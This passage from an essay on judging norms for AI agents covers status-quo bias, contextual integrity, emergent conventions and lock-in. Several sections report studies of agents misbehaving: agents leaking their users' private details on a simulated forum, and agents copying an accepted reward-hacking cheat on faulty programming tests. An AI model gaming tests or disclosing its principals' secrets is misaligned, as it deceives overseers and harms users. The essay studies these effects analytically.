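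Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which they illustrate with a poisoned water supply. The poison slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

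This version is less reliable for norms. Suppose a fault in the clinic's software exposes records to outsiders, so the clinic makes staff request permission for each record until engineers fix the fault. If the staff want to keep the procedure afterwards, this may only be because they have already learned it. In the poison case, society still has to adjust to higher intelligence when the poison disappears, so people judging at that point take the difficulty of adjusting into account. The clinic's staff have already adjusted, so their wish to continue doesn't show that another clinic should adopt the procedure.

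The reversal test also has limits that matter for AI agents. It needs a parameter that can go up or down, but an agent phoning a restaurant faces a yes-or-no choice about whether to say it is a machine. Bostrom and Ord apply the test only to judgements about consequences, so it can't show that a physician is biased if she keeps a secret because she promised to. They note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a good stopping point than a narrow one. Agents often cause large changes, as when they hold most of a town's restaurant tables.

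### Valuing something because it exists

Some philosophers think it can be rational to favour an existing thing even if its replacement would be slightly better. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses "status quo bias" to mean any tendency to prefer an outcome because it is the status quo, which is a more neutral definition than Bostrom and Ord's. He argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational.

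Nebel relies on a principle from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. He gives the example of Job in the Bible, who loses his children and later has ten more. Job still had reason to want his first children to live, however good the new ones were. Someone who thinks the replacements make up for the loss has misunderstood what it is to value a person. Nebel suggests that valuing a great painting, a culture or an institution is similar, and he counts practices and traditions among the things that can be valuable.

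On this view, an evaluator can pass the reversal test by pointing out that a change in either direction would damage something valuable. This might apply to the confidence between patients and physicians, which many people value as part of what medicine is. It doesn't seem to apply to the custom of giving a restaurant a name and a phone number, which is merely useful. Nebel doubts that the principle covers every case of attachment. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter version that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected until it brought the old one back. Nebel thinks the original Coke probably wasn't valuable for its own sake, though some might see it as part of American culture.

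Cohen's principle also gives only a limited reason to favour existing norms. Nebel calls his defence a partial rescue because the reasons for a change may still be stronger, and he accepts that keeping an unjust arrangement preserves something bad. In the model, the norm's value as an existing practice would add to the loss from departing from it. If *p* is 0.5, that value would have to be more than 5 to change the result.

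A blog essay, *Against Conservatism About Value*, objects that Cohen's principle simply turns status-quo bias into a theory. People irrationally favour what exists, so we would expect them to find the principle plausible even if it were false. This is a good reason to trust the intuition less, but it doesn't refute the principle. The electricity study shows that people tend to keep a familiar service, which is weak evidence about whether Job should have accepted new children as replacements for those he lost.

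Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends the bias differently. He argues that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value, and he questions the attempt to remove them. They may well have served people in the past, but, like the sweet tooth, they need not be useful now. An instinct to distrust the unfamiliar could have protected people from strange food and strangers without helping us decide whether a shopping agent should identify itself.

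### O'Neill's procedure and Chesterton's fence

O'Neill tries to make the presumption in favour of existing norms depend on reasons of this kind. In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, she promises a "principled presumptive conservatism". She defines a context's integrity as the extent to which its norms and practices advance its participants' shared ends, a definition that depends less on existing norms than Nissenbaum's does.

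At many firms, employees avoid telling each other what they earn. To see how her procedure works, suppose some employees at one such firm ask their AI agents to compare their salaries and report any large differences between people who do the same job.

The evaluator first finds a prima facie violation, because the agents are likely to disrupt an entrenched norm. She then considers how the change affects people's individual ends and the ends they share. Secrecy about pay spares people some envy and embarrassment, but it also lets the firm pay two people differently for the same work without either finding out. If she concludes that the norm mostly hinders shared ends, such as fair pay and trust between colleagues, the violation is not genuine. If the norm advances those ends, the violation is genuine, and she still has to decide whether it is problematic. Here she may reject the shared ends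 themselves or appeal to ethical principles that nobody at the firm accepts.

O'Neill combines this procedure with a version of Chesterton's fence. G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it, and who is told to find out what it is for first. In O'Neill's version, we should be cautious about changing an entrenched part of normative life if we don't understand why it exists, since it may serve a shared end.

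The model suggests how much this advice is worth. Suppose the evaluator could find out for certain whether the norm is sound before deciding. She would then depart from it only if it was bad, which gives an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*G*:

| Probability that the norm is sound | Best result without an inquiry | Result with an inquiry | Value of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
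| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The inquiry is most valuable when she can't otherwise decide, but it also has some value at 0.5, where she would depart from the norm if she had to choose immediately. Chesterton's fence is therefore mainly a reason to find out what a norm does. It justifies keeping the norm only until she has had a fair chance to find out.

In her 2023 reply to van de Poel, O'Neill says the presumption should be weaker for recent norms, because an older norm has had more time to become useful and society has had more time to notice and reduce its bad effects. Many things that people regard as traditional are fairly recent, and her examples include the nuclear family and practices related to photography. The presumption should also be weaker when people understand what a norm does, since they can then change even a very old one with some confidence. The same applies when conditions are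 very different from those in which the norm developed, because its survival is then weaker evidence that it works now. She adds that a recent element such as the internet may still call for caution if many other practices have come to depend on it.

These factors don't always favour the new technology. Restaurants have long let diners hold spare tables, but we understand why this was harmless before AI agents made booking effortless. So by O'Neill's criteria, the presumption in favour of the practice is now weak. A strong presumption would have protected the agents, because they were only doing what restaurants had long let diners do.

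### Van de Poel's objections

Van de Poel thinks evaluators should consider contextual integrity, but he doubts O'Neill's approach can detect every moral problem. Coal plants damage the environment and may endanger humanity's future, yet they didn't necessarily break an entrenched norm, because many norms formed before environmental damage was a major concern. Digital technology can similarly give more power to those who already have it without breaking any norm.

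O'Neill grants that some harmful changes don't threaten contextual integrity, but argues that her procedure can still identify them. The evaluator considers the effects on people's ends whether or not the technology breaks a norm. At the last step, a dissenter in a society that cares only about industry and wealth could argue that nature has value in itself and reject the coal plants. If existing norms serve shared ends poorly, the evaluator can also conclude that the society had little integrity to begin with and needs more equal norms.

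The reply succeeds as a defence of the whole procedure, but partly because it lets the evaluator go beyond contextual integrity. The dissenter rejects the coal plants because of what she already believes about nature, and someone without that belief could follow the same steps and approve the plants. Van de Poel makes a related complaint about O'Neill's term "ends", which covers all of a person's evaluative attitudes, including mistaken ones. He suggests human capabilities as one possible alternative standard. An evaluator using it would ask, for instance, whether the technology leaves people better able to stay healthy.

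Van de Poel's second objection is that norms may last because they serve the powerful or the existing social order, and such norms can be deeply immoral. This weakens the argument that a lasting norm is probably a good one. Secrecy about pay, for example, may have lasted because employers benefit from it and employees risk trouble if they break it. An evaluator can partly allow for this by asking whether the people a norm disadvantages could have changed it. If they could, its survival is reasonable evidence in its favour, but if they couldn't, she should lower her estimate of *p*, however old the norm is.

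He also argues that changing too slowly is sometimes the greater danger, and gives climate change as an example. The contraceptive pill shows the harm a delay can do. According to van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on disruptive technologies, the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose dramatically soon after the pill became available to unmarried women. Other social changes contributed, but a norm that kept the pill from unmarried women probably prevented some of them from having a career.

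Chesterton's fence sets no time limit on the inquiry, but one can be estimated from the model. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the evaluator would gain 20 by leaving a bad norm at once, but 2 less for each year of delay. Departing at once has an expected value of 5. An inquiry that lasts *t* years has an expected value of 0.5 × (20 − 2*t*), or 10 − *t*, so it is worth making if it takes less than five years. The limit would be much shorter for a problem such as climate change, where each year of delay does more damage.

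But some departures call for caution because they are hard to undo. Diamantis argues that courts applying contextual integrity would correct their mistakes unevenly. If a judge wrongly forbids a company's use of data, the company can return with a slightly different version, but if the judge wrongly allows it, the people affected can't easily get another hearing and gradually come to expect the practice. The harm from a wrong departure would then continue for years, so *L* should be high. A trial that people can easily reverse has a low *L*. If *L* were 2 instead of 10, the evaluator should try a departure even when she is 80% confident in the old norm, because the expected gain of 4 would exceed the expected loss of 1.6.

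O'Neill answers the charge of slowness by distinguishing two ways her approach is conservative. She advises care with deeply rooted norms, especially ones we don't understand, and she judges a change by the evaluator's current ends. Neither requires the evaluator to keep a tradition that serves those ends badly. She argues that people usually have reason to look for improvements, as they did throughout the centuries when many women died in childbirth. She imagines an evaluator who approves of artificial wombs because they would greatly improve the health of parents and infants, even though they would disrupt some of the oldest norms.

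This is a good answer to the charge that the evaluator would protect traditions for their own sake. But her present ends can also reflect what she is used to. O'Neill regards starting from one's own ends as essential to rational decision-making, and it is hard to see where else anyone could start. The evaluator can at least consult people in a different position, such as employees who remain underpaid because of a norm of secrecy.

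### A biased filter before a fair evaluation

The objection about coal plants is more serious for the shorter procedure in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary. Under that procedure, the analysis ends if a practice conforms to a norm, so only practices that don't conform are evaluated. This selection can favour the status quo even if every evaluation is fair.

Suppose 100 practices come up for review. Seventy conform to existing norms, and the other thirty either breach a norm or fall into a gap. The evaluator never makes a mistake about the practices she evaluates. With invented numbers of harmful practices, the result might be:

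| | Practices | Harmful ones | Harmful ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conform to a norm | 70 | 7 | 0 |
| Breach a norm or fall into a gap | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 12 |

She rejects every harmful practice that departs from norms and none of the harmful ones that conform. Eighty-eight practices remain in use, including seven harmful ones, all of which conform. Anyone who checked only her thirty evaluations would find no bias. The filter also makes the developers of the eighteen harmless practices that depart from norms wait for an evaluation, and some may give up.

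A court would filter out even more changes. Diamantis observes that somebody has to notice a departure from the norm before anyone sues, so a small enough change may never reach a judge. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) makes a similar argument about cameras and sensors in doorbells, glasses and watches. The law bases its thresholds on social norms and ignores very small intrusions, although many of them together can leave people with little privacy. Ignoring them also helps people get used to being watched, which shifts the thresholds.

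O'Neill's procedure avoids the filter, because the evaluator considers effects on people's ends in every case. But she then has to do 100 evaluations instead of thirty. A remedy that takes less work is to check a sample of the seventy practices that conform. Ten picked at random would include one harmful practice on average. She could do better by looking at practices whose scale or speed has changed. Suppose AI agents have greatly expanded twenty of the seventy, including the table bookings, and five of the seven harmful practices are among those twenty. Then one in four of the practices she checked would be harmful, compared with one in ten if she picked at random.

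### Bias when there is no norm

The presumption in favour of entrenched norms doesn't apply to a practice that no norm covers. An evaluator can still be biased towards the familiar, though, because the absence of the practice is also a status quo.

This happens if she treats every gap as a violation. In the model, she then acts as if a norm against the practice existed and she were confident in it. Nobody has tried such a norm, so it has no record of working, and nobody has relied on others to follow it. Only the argument about the burden of proof still applies. She can reasonably ask a developer to explain what its agent does, but she can't reasonably assume the agent is doing something wrong because the explanation is new.

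It can also be unclear which outcome is the status quo. Nebel notes that this depends on what is being compared, since a Coca-Cola drinker may be loyal to the brand more than to the taste. Suppose a user copies her AI agent into an email thread with her friends. She could argue that the agent preserves the status quo, because people have always been able to keep the emails they receive. Her friends could reply that nobody has ever been able to recall every message instantly and use it for an errand. Both are right, so an evaluator learns little by asking who is defending the status quo. The evaluator has to compare how the friends are affected if the agent remembers their messages and if it forgets them.

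The reversal test is hard to use here because there may be no present value to raise or lower, as when nobody has yet decided how long the agent may keep the messages. An evaluator who suspects herself of bias could instead adapt Nebel's suggestion that a preference probably comes from status-quo bias if we would lose it on learning that the outcome wasn't the status quo. Suppose she wants to forbid an agent from asking twenty shops for their price before it buys a kettle. She can imagine that agents have done this for thirty years and that a shopkeeper now proposes a limit of three shops. If she would reject his limit, she may object to the practice today only because it is unfamiliar.

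The comparison isn't perfect, because after thirty years shops would have adapted and customers would rely on the service. She should set those differences aside before drawing a conclusion. The same exercise can reveal a bias towards novelty, which Mussgnug sees in the habit of treating AI as if it raised new ethical questions. A developer that wants its agent to ignore a norm can ask whether it would accept the same conduct from a firm using ordinary software.

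The choice of comparison can also introduce bias. A company can pick an older activity with convenient norms, then defend the borrowed norm as if people in the new setting had always followed it. The model can show how much less protection a borrowed norm deserves. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a norm is sound in libraries, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the reasons for it also apply to AI assistants. If they don't, she gives the norm a 50% chance of being sound. Her confidence in it should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%, just above the two-thirds she needs to keep it. If the chance that the reasons apply is only 50%, her confidence falls to 65%, and she should set the norm aside.

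## How new norms form among AI agents, harden and can be revised

A practice that no norm covers today may be governed by one within a year. Suppose a user's AI agent wants a table at a busy restaurant and mentions that she kept all of her last thirty bookings. The restaurant's agent finds her a table. Other agents start sending their users' attendance records because this seems to work, and restaurants come to expect them. Eventually a diner whose agent sends no record can't get a table on a Friday.

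This can happen without anybody deciding on it. Suppose that out of 100 diners, 50 never miss a booking, 30 miss one in ten and 20 miss one in four. A restaurant that knows nothing about a diner expects her to miss 8% of her bookings. Once the 50 most reliable diners send their records, the rest miss 16% on average, so the 30 who miss one in ten look better if they send theirs too. Once they do, restaurants will assume that anyone who stays silent misses one in four, even if she only wanted to keep her history private.

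An evaluator who looks at the practice in its first week finds no established norm, but two years later she finds what appears to be an entrenched one, which the presumption in favor of existing norms would protect. She therefore needs to know how such practices spread and whether this one deserves that protection.

### Agents that agree on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can form a convention without being told to. They put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in the pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its own last five rounds, but the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

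With each of the four models, groups settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The agents got there by keeping a letter that matched and switching when it didn't. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a first-round match and switched 97.3% of the time after a first-round mismatch.

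The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M about 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance, but by its third choice it chose M 56% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this built up over repeated interactions until most groups settled on M, a preference that a developer testing one agent at a time would have missed.

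Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. At 2%, in a group of 48, one such agent was enough. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. All four models are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Still, a single company might run enough of the agents to change a convention, so an evaluator can't assume that it reflects what most of them would have chosen.

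### Agents that copy leaks and cheats

Agents can also pick up harmful habits from each other. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days of a Reddit-like forum for 2,533 AI agents running on three OpenAI models. Each agent had a private profile of its invented user, with about 97 details on subjects such as health, money and work. Roughly 2,500 of 111,000 posts and replies revealed something from a profile. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when they followed a leaking reply, compared with 1.6% when they followed one that didn't leak.

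Priyanshu and colleagues describe this as contagion, but they didn't randomise which replies an agent saw. Leak rates also differed greatly between the forum's communities. Fewer than 2% of messages contained a leak in some technical communities, compared with more than 16% in the introductions community. A leak therefore suggests that the conversation is in a community where agents leak often.

Suppose, using invented shares, that one reply in twenty is in a community where 16% of replies leak, the rest are in communities where 1% do, and no agent influences another. About 1.8% of all replies would leak, as in the simulation. The rate would be 7.9% after a leaking reply and 1.6% after a clean one. So differences between communities could account for more than half of the reported gap, though probably not all of it.

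*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers stronger evidence that agents copy each other. In 17 experiments, more than 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to write code that merely tricked the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents that worked alone, only 7% cheated.

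Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted records and changed one feature at a time. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it didn't. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

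Agents probably copied the cheat both because the label made it seem permitted and because the record showed them how to do it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission had some effect. But in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. Cheating rose to 30% over four rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. All the tasks involved code, so it isn't clear how readily agents would copy a leak or an unfair bargaining tactic.

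### Why a regularity is not yet a norm

Nearly every agent in Vaid's teams cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. The people who set the task had forbidden cheating, and an agent that refused would have wronged nobody. A regularity among agents helps an evaluator predict what they will do, but it doesn't entitle anyone to demand that they do it.

The agents in the letter game adjusted to each other's choices, which resembles the behaviour of Bicchieri's norm followers, but similar behaviour can have different causes. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn against assuming that machines have moral commitments because their behaviour follows familiar-looking patterns, and treat such patterns as a reason for research.

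People who rely on what agents do can gain a claim on how those agents behave. Suppose shops' delivery agents settle on the code "N4" for leaving a parcel with a neighbour, and couriers learn it. If an agent then uses N4 to mean something else, parcels will go astray, and couriers and customers can fairly complain. Because their claim comes from relying on the code, they have reason to want notice before it changes, but not to keep it forever.

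Priyanshu and colleagues argue that a community can change what seems locally appropriate to an agent. This may explain why an agent reveals its user's illness after other agents have revealed their users' illnesses. That influence doesn't make the disclosure appropriate, because the users took no part in the forum and never agreed to its practices. An evaluator should judge the disclosure by what the users and the other people it affects can reasonably expect.

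### Tests for when a new norm earns the presumption

The presumption shouldn't protect a practice just because many people have come to expect it. As with an old norm, the survival of a new one is poor evidence that it works if the people it affects can't object to it, leave it or correct its mistakes. An evaluator can therefore ask the following questions:

| Test | Parcel code | Attendance records | Posting users' secrets |
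|---|---|---|---|
| Do people follow it and expect others to? | Yes | Restaurants do, but some diners may not know about it | No |
| Could those affected object before it spread? | Yes, if shops told couriers | Only if agents told diners | No |
| Can they leave at little cost? | Yes, by writing the instruction in full | No, they lose Friday tables | Only by withdrawing their agents |
| Can they correct mistakes? | Yes | Only if restaurants accept corrections | Hardly, since others have read the post |
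| Does it serve the context's purposes? | Yes | Partly | No |

The parcel code passes every test, so an evaluator can presume that agents should use it. Posting users' secrets fails every test. The attendance records help restaurants plan, but they make it harder for newcomers to dine out and leave diners little choice about sharing their history, so the evaluator should assess this practice on its merits without presuming in its favour.

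*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes a further requirement, that a new norm be demonstrably better than another one. It might correct an error in the old norm or deal with something the old norm left out. Attendance records could meet this requirement if restaurants would otherwise know nothing about who will turn up. But a small refundable deposit might also reduce missed bookings without revealing where a diner has eaten. Somebody should show that the records work better than deposits before the presumption applies to them. The answer could vary between towns, because deposits are harder for people with little money.

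Many good human norms would fail some of these tests. A driver can't opt out of the rule about which side of the road to use, and children don't get to object to the grammar of their first language. When a norm fails a test, an evaluator needs some other evidence that it is good, which is easy to find for a traffic rule.

### When the baseline has moved

People may also pass these tests because they no longer notice what they have lost. An objection associated with the legal scholar Lisa Austin, author of *Privacy and the Question of Technology* (2003), is that people who get used to surveillance come to expect it. If an evaluator compares surveillance only with current expectations, a company can make it acceptable by getting people used to it.

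Boa (2009) quotes Austin as arguing that attention to the distinctive features of information technology can show what is at stake. An evaluator can then examine those features as well as people's expectations. A speaker on openparliament.ca said they expected to be seen while walking down a street, but would be troubled if somebody followed them everywhere for 24 hours. The follower would still learn far more than a passer-by even if everyone got used to being followed.

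The baseline can move in steps that each seem minor. For example, booking agents might send restaurants attendance records in the first year, then add the diner's average bill in the second, the names of her usual companions in the third, and her location that evening in the fourth. An evaluator who compares each year with the one before sees only one new item, but if she compares the fourth year with the time before agents, she sees that a restaurant used to receive a name and a phone number and now receives a profile. Courts may miss this too, because, according to *Privacy Nicks*, a higher chance of future privacy problems isn't enough to trigger legal action.

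An evaluator can guard against this by recording what people shared before a practice began and comparing later versions with that record. The comparison should go back to the last arrangement that somebody properly evaluated, even if people are used to a newer one. The original baseline shouldn't be permanent, since people may have good reasons to share more. If diners and restaurants reviewed the attendance records and accepted them, those records could become the new baseline. The names of a diner's companions would still need a separate review.

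### Agents that repeat the past

A norm is locked in when it has become very hard to change, even when there are good reasons to. Agents could cause lock-in by repeating past conduct so consistently that they remove the small deviations through which norms usually change.

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (2018) shows how these deviations can revise a norm. Suppose Alice answers her phone in a meeting and explains that her sick father is calling. Her colleagues excuse her, and the rule against taking calls acquires an exception for emergencies. The researchers simulated agents that decided whether to let a phone ring. When agents that broke a norm explained their circumstances, the groups learned norms better and needed fewer sanctions. If an agent had learned from past meetings to silence every call, Alice would not have answered, and her colleagues would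 have had no occasion to make the exception.

A restaurant manager might once have given tables to diners who had no booking history because they had just moved to town, and found that newcomers usually turn up. If the restaurant's agent has learned to refuse such diners, the restaurant never gets the evidence that refusing them is a mistake.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related effect on users. In their model, a user's values move towards whatever suits her present circumstances, but her assistant pulls them back towards its picture of her, which it has built from her past. The assistant updates this picture as she changes. In its simplest form, with one value and no friends or random changes, each round works like this:

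- New value = old value + *w* × (what now suits her − old value) + *α* × (assistant's picture − old value)
- New picture = (1 − *λ*) × old picture + *λ* × old value

Suppose the user's value and the assistant's picture of it both start at 0, a change in society means that 1 would now suit her, and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, she moves 65% of the way to 1 in ten rounds. With an assistant that pulls strongly (*α* = 0.4) but learns slowly (*λ* = 0.05), she moves 24% of the way. If the assistant learns quickly (*λ* = 0.5), she moves 45%. These weights are invented, but they show why an assistant that faithfully follows its user's past preferences can slow her adjustment to the change.

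Tomašev and colleagues also identify a "trust trap", in which users in their model rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both have fallen behind the world around them. One remedy they test is to weaken the assistant's influence when its user is struggling to adapt. But the model assumes that society is moving in a good direction, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held its user to her older values might protect her.

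### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could also lock in a false belief. In their model, many users try to estimate an unknown number from their own measurements. Each user gives an AI system her estimate and her confidence in it, and the system sends back a combined estimate. Users treat this as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the system, so they count the same measurements twice. The system then learns from their increased confidence, and the process repeats.

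The outcome depends on the number of users *n*, the weight *a* that the system gives each user's report, and the weight *b* that each user gives the system's. When the system sends out one unit of confidence, *n* × *a* × *b* units come back to it. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, a quarter of a unit returns, so the feedback fades. If both weights are 0.2, four units return, and the feedback eventually outweighs the measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that if *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group has zero probability of settling on the truth, however long it keeps measuring.

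With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to reach this threshold, but this result depends on the system adding up reports as if each came from a separate witness. If it averaged them instead, giving each a weight of 1/*n*, the product would equal *b*. Lock-in would then require users to trust the system more than they trust their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They leave open how fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge would affect the loop.

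Their simulation used 100 agents running GPT-4.1 Nano, with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that language models can behave as the hypothesis predicts. However, the agents received no new evidence from the world, and people might be more stubborn.

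Qiu and colleagues also analysed about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT on a site that gave access to it. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model, the trend in variety turned downwards. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

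These data are weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials. Users may have changed what they asked because a new model was better at some tasks. And people can write about fewer topics without becoming harder to persuade.

The model also concerns facts, whereas a norm may have no true value for people to get wrong, but double counting is still a risk. Restaurants may expect attendance records because agents send them, and that expectation may be why agents send them. An evaluator who counted the expectation and the behaviour as two separate signs of a good norm would make the same mistake as the users in the model. She should ask whether anyone wanted the records before agents began sending them.

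Developers may be able to reduce this problem by training models to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In a simulated feedback loop in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), this training reduced drift and errors by an average of 65% to 91%, depending on the model and measure. The simulation used a formula in place of people, so it doesn't show how users would respond.

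### The first vendor's default

Where no norm exists, the first company to offer a product can create one through its default settings. Suppose the most popular booking agent sends restaurants each user's attendance records unless the user turns this off, and most users never look at the setting. Restaurants then design their systems around the records, and the next company to sell a booking agent has to send them too.

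The scoring in Ashery and colleagues' letter game can illustrate how such a default hardens. If 60% of the agents that an agent meets use one letter, it earns an average of 40 points a round by using that letter and 10 by using the alternative, so the alternative would have to be worth 30 extra points to attract it. Once 95% use the first letter, that rises to 135 points. A better rule that would have succeeded early on may therefore fail if somebody proposes it two years later.

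Some people doubt that markets get stuck like this. A comment on *What is lock-in?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the conclusion that the danger exists more in theorists' minds than in real markets. AI agents may make some changes easier. If couriers replaced N4 with a better code, a developer could update every delivery agent overnight. Withdrawing the attendance records would be harder, because restaurants might have stopped taking deposits and diners with good records would want to keep their advantage.

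Developers also set defaults through general documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Since these are public, people outside the companies can object to them, but the companies decide whether to change them. Tomašev and colleagues added a shared set of developer-chosen values to their model and found that it made different groups more alike, even when the groups had little influence on each other. They suggest that developers could instead write families of principles for different contexts. A developer could then leave a question open where a context has no settled norm, instead of giving every user the same answer.

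### Interim rules

An agent still has to act before people have agreed on a norm. Five interim rules would help: ask the principal, disclose what the agent is doing, prefer reversible steps, respect refusals by third parties, and set a date for review.

If the first booking agent had followed them, it would have asked its user before mentioning her past bookings. It would have told the restaurant where the record came from and how many bookings it covered. Since a restaurant can't easily forget what it has learned, the agent would have said only that she had missed no bookings that year, without listing the places. It would have sent nothing to a restaurant that didn't want records. Its supplier would have reviewed the practice after six months.

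These rules protect different people. Asking the principal mostly protects her, and she'll probably agree if it gets her a table, even though other diners then come under pressure to share their records. Disclosure gives restaurants and those diners a chance to object. Reversible steps limit the harm if the practice turns out to be bad. Respecting refusals protects third parties, although a refusal may be unreasonable, as when a large shop bars every agent. Even then, if the agent obeys while somebody challenges the policy, its user usually loses only one purchase.

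The timing of an objection also matters. Vaid had honest agents post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. People may react differently, but a developer can at least let them object before it approves a practice for all its agents.

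A review date also needs someone with the power to act on the result. Jenkins and colleagues argue that researchers should work out who may suspend or revoke an agent's approval, what evidence would justify renewing it, and when a single certification is enough. They add that effective oversight requires access to the relevant facts. The booking agent's supplier has these facts but profits from the practice, so restaurants and diners should take part in the review. Reviewers could work from totals, such as how often newcomers fail to get a table, because a full log of everyone's meals would create another privacy problem.

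### Too many questions, and rules that stay

The most obvious drawback of interim rules is the number of questions agents must ask their users. An agent that runs ten errands a day and meets three unsettled choices on each would ask 30 questions. If each took 20 seconds to answer, its user would spend ten minutes a day on them. She would probably start approving everything without reading it, so the questions would no longer protect anyone.

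The agent could ask only when a step is hard to reverse or could harm a third party, and remember her answer for similar cases. If this applied to one choice in ten, she would face three questions a day and spend about a minute answering them. But the agent would have to recognise which choices matter, and an agent that sees no harm in typing a home address into a restaurant's form won't ask about it.

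Interim rules can also outlast their purpose. Users and businesses adapt to them, and after a year a temporary rule may be as hard to change as any other default, so it should expire unless somebody makes a case for renewing it. For example, agents would stop sending attendance records after six months unless the review found that the records had helped. Restaurants would need to know the end date from the start so that they didn't give up taking deposits.

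The reviewers should also decide beforehand what would count as success, because by the time of the review the records will seem normal. They might require that missed bookings fall by a quarter without newcomers waiting longer for a table. To tell whether the records caused any improvement, the reviewers could leave a few towns out of the trial. Restaurants there would keep using deposits or phone calls, so these alternatives would still be in use if the records failed.
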